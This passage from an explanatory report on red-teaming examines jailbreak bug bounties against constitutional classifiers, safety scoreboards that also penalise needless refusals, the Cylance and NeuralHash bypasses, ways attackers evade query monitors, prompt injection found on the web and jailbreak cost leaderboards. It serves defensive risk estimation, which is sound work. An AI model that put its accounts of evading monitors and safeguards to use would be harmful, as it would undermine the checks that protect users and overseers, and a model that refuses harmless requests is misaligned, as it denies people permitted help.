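The private and public results do not clearly contradict each other. By the rule of three, no successes among 183 people is compatible with a success rate of up to 1.6% per person. At that rate, 339 similar people would produce five or six successes on average. This is only a rough check because the systems, questions and participants differed, but the private test was too small to rule out the public result.

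The software developer Simon Willison objected to the goal itself, because he thought a jailbreak that answered only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues reply in effect that a novice needs reliable help with nearly every step of a long process. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6^10, or 0.6%. This argument is reasonable for attackers who depend entirely on the model, but weaker for those who can find the missing steps elsewhere. The outcome could also have been different with another ten questions, since more than 30 reports contained an answer to the easiest question and four contained an answer to the hardest.

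### The 2026 successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested the older design again along with three newer ones. The exchange classifier reads each answer together with the request. The two-stage version uses a cheap classifier to select suspicious exchanges for a better one, and the production version replaces the cheap classifier with an even cheaper check on the language model's internal activity. The researchers counted high-risk findings, which are attacks that answered more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The last column below adds exact 95% intervals for the rates, treating the findings as independent:

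| System | Attempts | High-risk findings | Findings per million attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 10–32 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1–32 |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 3–21 |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.1–28 |

The production system has the lowest rate, and Cunningham and colleagues call it the most robust of the four. That may be true, but all the intervals overlap. If the production system were no better than the older design, there would be about a 15% chance that it accounted for at most one of the two systems' 14 findings. Attempts by the same person are also not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

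Nobody in the programme found a universal jailbreak for the production system in about 1,736 hours. Nobody in the programme found one for the two-stage version either, but outside experts did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The programme's failure to find one therefore depended on its people and tools as well as on the classifier. Automated attackers are also improving. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) describes an automated system at Anthropic that did better than human participants in nearly all the tests and found weaknesses in safety classifiers within 48 hours. Thousands of hours of human testing without a universal jailbreak are therefore less reassuring than they would have been in 2025.

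The evidence that the production system reduces computing and flagged traffic is much stronger. It used about one-fortieth as much computing as the exchange classifier and 3.5% as much as the older design. In a month-long trial in which it blocked nothing, it flagged 0.05% of production traffic. That is about a third less than the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured themselves for an implementation of the older design. They also compare it with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper, which suggests a much larger reduction of nearly 90%.

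### Two public scoreboards

Gray Swan's tracker and the Artificial Analysis Safety Index rank language models by safety but measure different things. Gray Swan reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets a model to help with chemical or biological weapons. In November 2026, the figure for chemical weapons was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Lower is better, and a model that refused every request would get a perfect score of 0%.

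The tracker's figures are for one attempt, but attackers can try again. If every target were equally weak and the attempts independent, an attacker making 50 attempts would succeed at least once 51% of the time against the OpenAI model and 95% of the time against the Google model. If the successes all came from a few fixed weak spots, the rates would stay at 1.4% and 5.7%. The models rank the same under both assumptions, but the estimated risk is very different.

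Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that also penalises needless refusals. It averages the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of similar harmless requests that it answers, with more weight on the refusals. The index draws on five evaluations, one of which tests whether models still refuse under common adversarial techniques. It includes only harms that almost everyone condemns, which should avoid some of the problems caused by requests that are not really harmful.

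A combined score can hide large differences in security. If refusals had a weight of two-thirds, a model that refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones would score 89.3. A model that refuses 87% and answers 94% would get the same score, although it complies with 13 times as many harmful requests. A company choosing a customer-service chatbot may reasonably prefer the second model, but anyone worried about attackers needs to see the two rates separately.

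For its index, Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' services, including any safety classifiers, and runs open models locally without classifiers. This matches what a motivated attacker would encounter, since anyone who downloads a model can leave the classifiers out. However, readers can't tell how much of a gap between an open model and a proprietary one comes from the models' own training.

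Scoreboards also differ in what they measure. The industry consortium MLCommons reports a "resilience gap", which is the share of acceptable answers without an attack minus the share under attack, with the same judges scoring both. A model that falls from 99% to 89% has a gap of 10 points, while one that falls from 80% to 75% has a gap of only 5, even though the second model gives more unacceptable answers both with and without an attack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, ranks models by how much money a reliable jailbreak costs.

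## Following the attack through the rest of the deployed system

To sell a banned knife on a marketplace, a seller has to get the listing past the classifier and the site's other checks, and the listing has to stay up until someone buys the knife. A red team that wants to know how many banned listings will reach buyers has to follow its attacks through all of these stages.

### What can still stop an attack

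| Part of the system | How it can stop the attack | Why it may not |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing, such as resizing and compression | It can wipe out small pixel changes | The attacker can allow for it when making the changes |
| A production model that differs from the tested one | The altered photograph may not fool it | It may have the same weakness, or a worse one |
| Further classifiers, such as one that reads the listing's text | They can catch what the image classifier missed | They may fail on the same listings |
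| Fixed rules, such as a hold on new accounts | Pixel changes do not affect them | The seller can wait, or use an older account |
| Rate limits | They block attacks that need many tries | An attacker with a copy of the model needs few |
| Human review | People recognise the knife | Reviewers see only the listings that the system sends them |
| Account bans | Each failure costs the seller something | The seller may open another account |
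| Patches | They close a weakness that someone has found | A variation on the attack may still work |

Developers of language models also typically combine several layers of defense. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists filtering the training data, training the model to refuse harmful requests, running classifiers on requests and answers, and checking who may use the model.

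### Transfer from a copy to the live system

Red teams often attack a copy of the classifier, either to avoid disrupting the live system or because a substitute is all they have. Whether the result applies to the live system depends on how well the attacks transfer to it.

Suppose the marketplace's team uploads the 900 altered photographs that evaded its copy of the classifier, and 720 of them (80%) pass the production classifier. It catches the other 180 because the live site compresses photographs and runs a newer version of the model. Results on a copy often overstate an attack's success. An attack fits its changes to one model's parameters, and its images often score just below the threshold, so a small difference between the copy and the live system can push the score back above it.

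Testing on the copy can also understate the danger. The company might use a smaller model in production for speed, or run it at a looser threshold. A real seller can react to a rejection, too. If the team made a new version of each of the 180 rejected photographs and half of the new versions passed, the share of items with at least one passing photograph would rise from 80% to 90%.

Eykholt and colleagues describe two cases of transfer outside the laboratory. Researchers used leaked scores from the email security company Proofpoint to train a substitute for its spam detector, then used attacks on the substitute to get past the real one. A red team at the security firm Kaspersky did something similar to the company's own malware detector. Attacks can therefore transfer to production systems, but we can't tell from these cases how often they succeed.

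### Why miss rates cannot simply be multiplied

The marketplace has a second image check, which normally misses 5% of banned listings. Since 80% of the attacks pass the production classifier, it is tempting to multiply and conclude that 4% will get through. But the company trained both models on the same photographs, and they have a weakness in common. When the team sends the 720 surviving photographs to the second check, it misses half of them:

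| | Predicted by multiplying | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Altered photographs uploaded | 900 | 900 |
| Pass the production classifier | 720 | 720 |
| Also pass the second check | 36 | 360 |
| Share that passes both | 4% | 40% |

The correct formula is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

The 5% comes from ordinary banned listings, while the formula needs the miss rate on photographs that have already fooled the production classifier.

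Measuring each check separately on attacked photographs is better, but it still doesn't show how many photographs pass both. Suppose that 720 of the 900 altered photographs pass the production classifier, and 450 pass the second check when the team tests it alone. The number that pass both could be anywhere from 270 to 450, depending on how much the two groups overlap. To find the actual number, the team needs the results of both checks for each photograph.

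A mistake here also distorts estimates for later layers. If the site bans sellers after three rejected uploads, and uploads are independent, a seller with a 4% chance per upload has about a 12% chance of getting a listing up before the ban. With a 40% chance per upload, this rises to about 78%.

### Cylance's malware classifier

CylancePROTECT was an antivirus product that used a neural network to decide whether a program was malicious. On 18 July 2019, two researchers at the Sydney firm Skylight Cyber announced what they called a universal bypass, a simple alteration that made the classifier accept malware as harmless. TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* quotes them as reporting that it worked on all ten of the top malware programs for May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384.

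The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public warning about the flaw, lists success rates of about 85% as reported and 50% in Cylance's own tests, and adds that an attacker would need little effort either way. That seems right, since at 50% an attacker with several malicious programs would need only about two tries on average.

BlackBerry (2019), which owned Cylance, replied three days after the announcement. It denied that the bypass was universal and said the technique defeated only one anti-malware component, in certain circumstances. The product also had defences that monitored memory and controlled scripts and devices. This was a reasonable objection to treating the classifier's failure as the product's failure, but BlackBerry gave no figure for how many of the altered programs the other defences would stop. That number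 can't be worked out from the researchers' quoted figures either, because they concern the classifier's score for each file.

BlackBerry added checks for tampering, changed the model so that a few features could no longer dominate the score, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. Customers received the patch automatically, and Cylance declared the problem fully remediated. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the published attack and make similar ones harder, but thought that the remaining features "almost certainly" left enough room for tampering. It inferred this from attacks on other neural networks, such as those for face recognition, rather than from a test of the patched product, which would have required a new attack designed for that version.

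The center advised customers to add detection elsewhere, such as on mail servers, and advised developers to keep using traditional signatures and rules alongside machine learning.

### Apple's NeuralHash

In August 2021 Apple proposed checking photographs being uploaded to iCloud against a database of known child sexual abuse images. A neural network called NeuralHash would reduce each photograph to a 96-bit fingerprint, meant to stay the same if someone resized or cropped the picture. The system sorted photographs into matches and non-matches, although Apple stressed that NeuralHash itself was not a classifier trained to recognise abuse. The system could fail by missing an abuse image or by matching an innocent one. An attacker might use collisions, innocent images with the same fingerprint as a listed one, to frame someone or to flood reviewers with false alarms.

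A developer extracted a version of NeuralHash from Apple's phone software that month. Anonymous users produced collisions within 48 hours of the code's publication, according to *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021). In *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021) later forced collisions for about 91% of 10,000 ordinary images, using dog photographs in place of the secret database.

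Apple replied that the extracted version was not the final one, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021). Apple also pointed to three safeguards: it could not examine any matches until an account had 30, its servers would then check those matches using a second, private fingerprint, and people would review any that remained.

The point about versions concerns whether the attack transfers from one version to another. The cryptographer Matthew Green expected the final version to have collisions too. Struppek and colleagues compared their copy with a separately extracted one on 100,000 images, and only a single bit differed. They could therefore be confident about the version they had, but the comparison gave no information about a version Apple had not released.

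Apple (2021) found 3 false matches among 100 million photographs. To be cautious, it assumed a rate of one in a million, about 33 times higher, and set the threshold at 30 to keep the probability of wrongly flagging any given account below one in a trillion. If false matches are independent, this holds for a library of up to about 5.8 million photographs.

In Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning*, the engineer Eric Rescorla called this procedure fairly reasonable without an attacker but useless against one. The calculation multiplies many small probabilities, and an attacker who can make one collision can make 30. The attacker would still need fingerprints from the database and a way to get all 30 images into the victim's photo library. Even then, reviewers would see that the images were innocent. The researcher Nicholas Weaver thought an attacker could at most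 annoy Apple's reviewers until they added a filter.

Apple designed its second fingerprint to reject deliberate collisions. Rescorla pointed out that it had to be secret as well as independent, since an attacker who knew both fingerprinting methods could try to match both. *Bugs in our Pockets* adds that a change that confuses one fingerprinting method is likely to confuse many others, and that researchers had already evaded combinations of methods. However, the software company Roboflow found that CLIP, a quite different model, easily distinguished two images that collided under NeuralHash. This suggests that a second check can catch collisions made for NeuralHash alone, but nobody had designed that pair to fool CLIP as well.

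In *More on Apple's iPhone Backdoor*, Schneier (2021) doubted that the second check was part of the original design, because the original specification did not discuss it. Apple's threat model from the same month does describe it.

The second fingerprint would examine only photographs that NeuralHash had already matched, so it could remove false matches but not recover missed abuse images. At the marketplace, by contrast, the second check examines photographs that the first has passed, so it can catch some of the first one's misses. Struppek and colleagues changed the fingerprints of all 10,000 of their test images with barely visible alterations. *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (2021) reports that even a black-box attack on systems of this type could succeed on more than 99.9% of images. Looser matching would make evasion harder, but by the paper's estimate it would probably flag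 more than a billion images wrongly each day. Apple's reply was therefore fairly strong on collisions but did not address evasion.

Apple postponed the feature in September 2021 after criticism that went well beyond collisions (Fortune, 2021). Privacy groups feared that governments would use the system to search for other material. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022 (KSL NewsRadio, *Apple abandons controversial plan to check iOS devices and iCloud photos*, 2022). In 2023, it explained that it saw no practical way to build the system without endangering users' security and privacy (TidBITS, *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning*, 2023). Because the system never launched, outsiders could not attack the threshold, the secret fingerprint and the reviewers together.

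### The case for judging the whole system

BlackBerry and Apple both answered, in effect, that critics had broken one part of the system and ignored the rest. Eykholt and colleagues make a similar argument about research on adversarial inputs in general, saying that researchers assume too much about what attackers can do and expect too much of defences. In their view, researchers typically let the attacker query the model without limit and ignore any monitoring around it, while reviewers expect a new defence to be nearly perfect on its own, against future attacks as well as known ones.

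Eykholt and colleagues offer some evidence that this discourages work on other kinds of defence. All 31 defences against adversarial inputs in an IBM toolbox either filter the inputs or try to improve the model's performance on them. They also counted 21 papers on such attacks and only 4 on defences at two major security conferences in 2023. They compare a classifier to a login page, which locks an account after several wrong passwords. An operator could likewise respond to a user who sends a suspicious series of images, without knowing whether any one of them would fool the model.

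To test this idea, they attacked classifiers of small photographs with and without Blacklight, a monitor that raises an alarm when recent queries are too similar. Each attack could continue until it succeeded or the monitor caught it. The table shows how many of 100 attacks succeeded:

| Attack | Training of the classifier | No monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box (PGD) | Ordinary | 100 | 41 |
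| White-box (PGD) | On attacked images | 100 | 7 |
| Black-box (Square Attack) | Ordinary | 100 | 24 |
| Black-box (Square Attack) | On attacked images | 100 | 13 |

Training on attacked images alone stopped none of the white-box attacks, and the monitor alone stopped 59. Multiplying the miss rates (100% × 41%) predicts that 41 attacks would get past both, but only 7 did. Without the monitor, the classifier trained on attacked images took about 21 queries to fool instead of 7, and a longer attack gives the monitor more chances to detect it. So layers can also work better together than multiplication predicts. Testing the classifier alone, with unlimited queries, would have shown no benefit from the training.

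The monitor raised no false alarms on about 132,000 images and voice commands from standard collections. Real traffic could be harder, because marketplace sellers often upload several nearly identical photographs of the same item, and a monitor that looks for similar images might flag them.

In Eykholt and colleagues' tests, attackers who sent enough unrelated images between attempts nearly always beat the monitor, although the extra queries take time or money and a wrong guess about the monitor's memory would get them caught. Attackers could also spread their queries over several accounts. Someone with a copy of the model can prepare the image elsewhere and send the live system only the finished version, leaving no series of queries to detect. The white-box rows in the table therefore describe an unusual attacker, who can see the model's gradients but still has to send every query past the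 monitor.

The main reply to the critique is that operators often cite outer layers that no outsider has tested. BlackBerry listed its other defences without success rates, and Apple kept its second fingerprint secret. Many defences inside models looked strong until someone designed an attack for them, and there is little reason to expect rate limits or monitors to hold up better. Outer layers can also fail together. For example, a stolen copy of the model makes both query limits and query monitoring much less useful.

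Eykholt and colleagues are right that a classifier's failure under unlimited attack is a poor estimate of the system's failure. But untested defenses don't justify a lower estimate, so an operator who wants to count account bans or human review should include them in the test.

### Steps for testing the whole chain

For the marketplace, such a test could go as follows:

1. **List every stage between the upload and the sale.** For each one, record the version, what it receives, and what happens when it flags something. A check that looks only at flagged listings cannot catch missed ones.
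2. **Compare the copy with the production system.** Send the same ordinary photographs through both and look for differences in the scores. If the scores differ, find out why before relying on attacks made against the copy.
3. **Test each stage separately on the same altered photographs.** Keep the result for every photograph, so that it is clear which ones several stages miss.
4. **Send the photographs through all the stages in order.** Record where each one stops. The team can use hidden listings, so that no buyer sees them.
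5. **Let the attackers adapt to the whole system.** Give them the feedback that a real seller would get, and let them change the photograph, the text and the account. The 900 photographs were made to fool one classifier, so a 40% pass rate may be too low for someone attacking both checks at once.
6. **Turn on the rate limits and bans.** Count the attempts, accounts and hours that each successful listing takes.
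7. **Test human review under normal conditions.** Mix the altered listings with ordinary ones, and give reviewers their usual workload and no warning.
8. **Follow the listings that get through.** Measure how long they stay up and whether anyone could buy from them in that time. After a patch, attack again with new photographs as well as the old ones.

The Frontier Model Forum reports that its members test safeguards both separately and together. Separate tests locate the weak component, and combined tests can expose failures in how components interact, even when each works correctly alone. If the marketplace can afford only one, the combined test gives a better estimate of how many banned listings will reach buyers. But from that result alone, the team might not discover that the two image checks share a weakness, and the company might pay for a third check trained on the same photographs.

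## Estimating the harm to expect in deployment

When the marketplace's red team sent its altered photographs through the live system, 40% of them passed both image checks. The company can't tell from this how many banned listings to expect next month, because most sellers may never use the attack. It needs an estimate of deployment risk, which is the harm to expect in actual use. The simplest estimate multiplies four quantities:

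expected harm = attempts × share of attackers able to use the method × success rate through the whole system × harm per success

The red team has measured only the success rate. The company has to estimate the rest from sales records, fraud investigations and judgement.

### One attack, two forecasts

Sellers submit 10,000 banned listings a month. Assume that 5% of them get through the whole system without any attack, and let u be the share of sellers who use the attack. The expected number of misses is then

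10,000 × [(1 − u) × 0.05 + u × 0.40].

| | Nobody uses the attack | 2% of sellers use it | 80% of sellers use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses without the attack | 500 | 490 | 100 |
| Misses with the attack | 0 | 80 | 3,200 |
| All misses | 500 | 570 | 3,300 |

Use might reach 80% if someone sold a simple tool that altered the photographs automatically. The classifier's laboratory miss rate is 95% in every column. Applying that rate directly to the month's listings would give an estimate of 9,500 misses, nearly three times as many as in the worst column.

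The formula treats all sellers as equally active. If the 2% who use the attack each post ten times as many banned listings as the others, they account for 17% of the listings, and the total rises to about 1,090. The company should therefore use the share of banned listings that involve the attack rather than the share of sellers who use it. The figure of 10,000 may also change, since an attack that works could bring back sellers who had given up on the site.

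If each missed listing costs the company $200 in refunds and investigations, the attack adds $14,000 a month at 2% use and $560,000 at 80%. An average like this is reasonable for kitchen knives but not for a mixture of knives and firearms, which need separate estimates. (A later section covers scales for the severity of a single finding.)

### Weighting scenarios by how likely they are

The marketplace formula is a small example of scenario-based risk assessment. Schwerdtner, Greßner and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment for Machine Learning Models*, define the risk of deploying a model as a weighted sum:

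risk = α₁ρ₁ + α₂ρ₂ + … , where the weights α add up to 1.

Each ρ is the average damage in one scenario, and its weight α is the probability of that scenario. The main example is a self-driving car in a city where fog and rain are common and there is a 0.1% chance that someone has tampered with a street sign. A disturbance that would be disastrous but can't occur in practice needs less attention than a milder one that occurs regularly. Adversarial risk, as defined in the opening section, is the special case in which an attacker alters every input in the most damaging way.

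Schwerdtner and colleagues also keep the results for each scenario separate. If the marketplace does the same, it can update its estimate from 2% use to 80% by changing the weights, without rerunning the attack.

This approach works better for weather than for attackers. Sellers will use an attack more often once they learn that it works, whereas a car's trouble with fog doesn't make fog more common. The weights may therefore change whenever the company changes its defences, so an earlier estimate may no longer hold.

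### Putting ranges on the inputs

Since nobody knows the inputs exactly, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) gives each parameter a three-point estimate. The marketplace might use these:

| Input | Low | Best estimate | High | Misses if only this input varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sellers using the attack | 0.5% | 2% | 10% | 518 to 850 |
| Success rate through the system | 25% | 40% | 60% | 540 to 610 |

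More red teaming would narrow only the range for the success rate, but most of the uncertainty comes from the share of sellers who try to disguise their goods. The company would learn more by investigating a sample of rejected listings to see how many of the sellers had tried this.

The estimate is 510 misses if both inputs are low and 1,050 if both are high, but both extremes are unlikely. A Monte Carlo simulation gives a more realistic spread by drawing a random value for each input, calculating the result and repeating this thousands of times.

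*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses such simulations to estimate the risk from nine kinds of cyberattack. Its models combine the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage. The researchers first estimated the risk with little or no use of AI, then estimated how the inputs would change if attackers used AI systems of a given ability. Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one of the scenarios. The researchers also had language models play the part of experts to produce estimates for many more inputs.

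The experts disagreed much more about the numbers of attackers and attempts and the size of the damage than about the chance of success, partly because a probability can't exceed 1, while the number of attackers has no obvious upper limit. Even so, red teams seem to measure the input that experts already agree on most.

Murray and colleagues recommend against using their exact figures to make decisions. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, lists validation of such models among the open questions. For now, these estimates are more useful for comparing two defences, or for finding which input matters most, than for predicting total harm.

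### When a single success is a disaster

The marketplace's harms add up. Twice as many missed knives cause roughly twice the harm, and preventing half of them is clearly worthwhile. For a safety classifier that stops people from getting help with weapons from a language model, the main concern may be whether a disaster happens at all. With n independent attempts and a chance q of disaster in each, the earlier formula for repeated attempts gives the chance of at least one:

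1 − (1 − q)^n.

| Chance per attempt (q) | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Over 1,000 attempts, a defence that cuts the success rate per attempt, q, from 1% to 0.1% lowers the expected number of disasters from ten to one. But the chance of at least one disaster falls only from near certainty to 63%. This improvement is excellent when the total harm is what matters, but it may be far too small when even one disaster is unacceptable.

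Few jailbreaks lead to a disaster, so q is much smaller than the attack success rate. The value of q also depends on the capability gain, which is how much a successful attack adds to what the attacker could already do with other tools. Suppose that 1,000 people a year try to misuse a model, that 5% of them find a working jailbreak, and that one in 1,000 of those goes on to cause a disaster that would not have happened otherwise. Then q is 0.005% and the yearly risk is about 4.9%. A red team can measure the 5%, but the one in 1,000 is closer to a guess. If that guess is off by a factor of ten in either direction, the yearly risk could be as low as 0.5% or as high as 39%.

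Attempts may not be independent, because one person can publish a jailbreak that many others then use. For the same average q, this dependence makes it somewhat less likely that any disaster happens but more likely that several happen at once.

If complaints about knives double, the marketplace can also investigate and correct its estimate. An operator trying to prevent a single catastrophe can't wait for such evidence, so it has more reason to act on a white-box result even if no one has yet used the attack.

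### How real attackers evade classifiers

Estimating the share of attackers who use a method requires evidence from outside the laboratory. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) presents three case studies and a review of published research, and argues that such evidence points to attackers using simple tactics.

The first case study describes Facebook's four layers of defence against spam. The system looks first for automated behaviour, then for fake or stolen accounts, then for unusual patterns of activity, and finally at the content of a post. The deep-learning classifiers that researchers usually attack work mainly in the content layer. A spammer whose post disappears typically can't tell which layer caught it, and the same post may get a different response next time.

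The second case study looked for adversarial inputs in real use, starting with the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. A search for "evasion" found two reports, and one for "adversarial machine learning" found six. The researchers then examined data from a security company's phishing detector, which was built from several image classifiers and analysed hundreds of thousands of real pages in July 2022. For the 40 most imitated websites, the detector was unsure about 9,174 pages and sent them to human analysts. The researchers went through about 4,600 of these pages until they found 100 that might be adversarial. The most common tactics were changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring its logo (23) and cropping (20). These tactics take little effort and require no knowledge of the classifier's gradients, although Apruzzese and colleagues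 acknowledge that they can't rule out that attackers used gradient methods.

A more serious weakness is that the sample contains only pages the detector classified with low confidence. A highly successful attack would make the detector classify a page as harmless with high confidence, so that page would never have reached the analysts. The study is therefore good evidence that phishers use simple tricks, but weak evidence that they rarely use anything else.

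The last case study is a 2021 competition in which contestants altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors. Four teams succeeded with every page against every detector:

| Place | Queries to the detectors | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| First | 320 | Two people, who finished on day 42 |
| Second | 343 | Not described |
| Third | 608 | One person, who finished on day 12 |
| Fourth | 9,982 | Mostly automated, probably with little human work |

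Researchers often measure the effort an attack takes by its number of queries. The winners used the fewest queries but may have spent the most working time, though the comparison is rough because they deliberately waited to see how the others did. A real phisher would probably choose the third or fourth team's approach unless the detector limited queries.

Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 88 papers from leading security conferences. Of these, 27% did not mention costs and only 20% included experiments on real systems. They recommend that every threat model cover the attacker's and the defender's costs, including human time. This is sensible because few attackers will use a working attack that costs more than it earns.

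Newer evidence shows attackers trying to influence language models that read web pages. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for instructions aimed at such models. They confirmed 15,300 cases on 11,700 pages, or about one page in 100,000. Not all were malicious, since some website owners were trying to protect their content or detect bots. In 5,200 controlled tests on 13 models, the highest compliance rate was 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text.

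In December 2025, Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a scam page designed to get an AI advertisement reviewer to approve it. The team knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked.

Prevalence and success rate are both low here, which fits the argument of Apruzzese and colleagues. However, Khodayari and colleagues found that a few recurring templates accounted for most of the cases. People were copying a method someone else had written, and the marketplace's 80% forecast depends on this kind of copying.

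### When a robust classifier is worth its cost

If attacks are rare, a more robust classifier may do more harm than good. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, make this argument with a simple model. An ordinary classifier has accuracy A, a share p of its inputs are attacks, and all of the attacks succeed. A robust classifier handles attacks as well as it handles other inputs, but its accuracy is lower by z. If every error costs the same, the two classifiers are equally good when

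z = pA.

If an ordinary classifier is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, a robust one has to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using. This comparison ignores the computation needed for training, which can easily be 100 to 1,000 times as much for a robust model.

The result changes if a successful attack costs more than an ordinary error, as Raff and colleagues expect in cases such as loan fraud. With a cost r times as high, the same comparison gives

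z = rpA / (1 − p + rp).

At r = 10, the robust classifier can lose 8.7 points of accuracy before it stops being worthwhile, compared with 0.95 points at r = 1.

Suppose the marketplace could buy a robust classifier that cuts the attackers' success rate from 40% to the ordinary 5%, but flags 0.2% of permitted goods instead of 0.1%, adding 9,990 false alarms a month. Suppose also that missing a banned listing does as much harm as 50 false alarms. If 2% of sellers use the attack, the classifier prevents 70 misses, equivalent to 3,500 false alarms, so the company should not buy it. If 80% use the attack, it prevents 2,800 misses, equivalent to 140,000 false alarms, and is clearly worth buying. The company breaks even when about 5.7% of sellers use the attack, so it only needs to know whether the actual share is above or below that level.

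Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should not build robust models now. They rate nine combinations of attack and attacker knowledge and find only two realistic, both of which involve evading a classifier without full access to it. They consider white-box evasion impractical for the typical company, because someone with that much access usually has an easier way to do damage. For instance, a person who could secretly alter a hospital scan to change a diagnosis could more easily alter the patient's record.

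Raff and colleagues prefer measures outside the model, such as requiring a credit card to sign up or retraining often enough that old attacks stop working. In one of their eight real-world cases, criminals in China used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past face recognition at a tax office and obtained $77 million. Raff and colleagues suggest registering people in person and giving them a cryptographic key, which would have avoided the problem without a more robust face classifier.

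They do allow important exceptions:

- Governments and their suppliers may face hostile states with enormous resources.
- Banks and other institutions are at continuous risk because a successful attack pays so well.
- Companies whose models go into other companies' products can pass a weakness on to many customers.
- Some products put the model in the attacker's hands. Raff and colleagues consider robust methods one of the few workable answers for Cylance's antivirus software, since anyone could install it and study it.

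Developers of powerful language models are probably exceptions too, because other companies build on their models and some attackers have a lot to gain.

The argument is a convincing warning against adding robustness without estimating the risk. It is less convincing as a general conclusion about most companies, because it depends on attacks being rare, and the evidence on real attacks has the gaps described above. Raff and colleagues also say that the values in their table come from the scenarios and their own judgement.

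### Could the share of attackers be wrong, or rise?

An attack that nobody detects leaves no record, so a lack of reported attacks may mean only that the attacks worked. Raff and colleagues recommend carefully checking a random sample of a classifier's decisions, which partly addresses this problem by putting an upper limit on how common attacks could plausibly be. The marketplace passes about 9.98 million listings a month. If reviewers checked 150,000 of them at random, at five seconds each, the work would take about 210 hours. They would find on average about 8 banned listings if nobody used the attack, 9 if 2% of sellers did, and 50 if 80% did. The audit would reveal a widespread attack within a month but could not detect a rare one. It also could not reliably show whether the share of sellers using the attack had passed the break-even point of 5.7%, because reviewers would find only 10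 or 11 banned listings at that point.

Attackers may also change their methods once easy ones stop working. Raff and colleagues accept this, and expect adversarial attacks to eventually become the easiest way to attack companies that improve only their ordinary security. They recommend including robustness in long-term plans. In a small example from the phishing competition, the winning team had planned to use a method that needed many queries, but switched to one based on expert knowledge after seeing that the leaders had used only a few hundred. A new query limit gives real attackers similar reasons to change methods. If the marketplace blocks the most common trick, it should expect some sellers who relied on it to try something else, and should estimate the share again.

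AI may reduce the skill that an attack requires. In seven of the nine scenarios that Murray and colleagues modelled, attackers with access to the best AI systems of the time posed a higher risk than those without. All four inputs to the models contributed to the increase, but AI did not consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones in the models. These are expert estimates about cyberattacks in general, so they give little guidance on how many sellers will learn to disguise a knife. They suggest, however, that a share measured before such tools existed may be too low.

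These objections make it risky to assume that a 2% share will stay at 2%, though they don't overturn the finding that most known attackers use simple methods.

### What an attack costs

The cost of an attack affects how many people use it. At the marketplace, the attack raises a seller's chance of success from 5% to 40%. If a banned listing that gets through earns $200, altering the photograph is worth $70 per listing on average. At that rate, a seller who pays an expert $5,000 to develop the attack needs 72 listings to recover the money, while a seller who buys a finished tool for $50 needs only one. Use could therefore jump from 2% to 80% without any change in the classifier or in the attack's success rate.

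FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard estimates this kind of cost for language models. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They collected 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, and tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that experts assembled. The harmful requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. A combination first had to work on at least half of 8 requests in a domain, and then on at least half of 24 new ones. It counted as a universal jailbreak if it then worked on at least 75% of the full set of 72.

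The results are from July 2026:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost per jailbreak found | Expected cost of finding the first, by domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 |

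The ranges for Grok and Gemini leave out biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak for either model and the estimate is again over $14,200.

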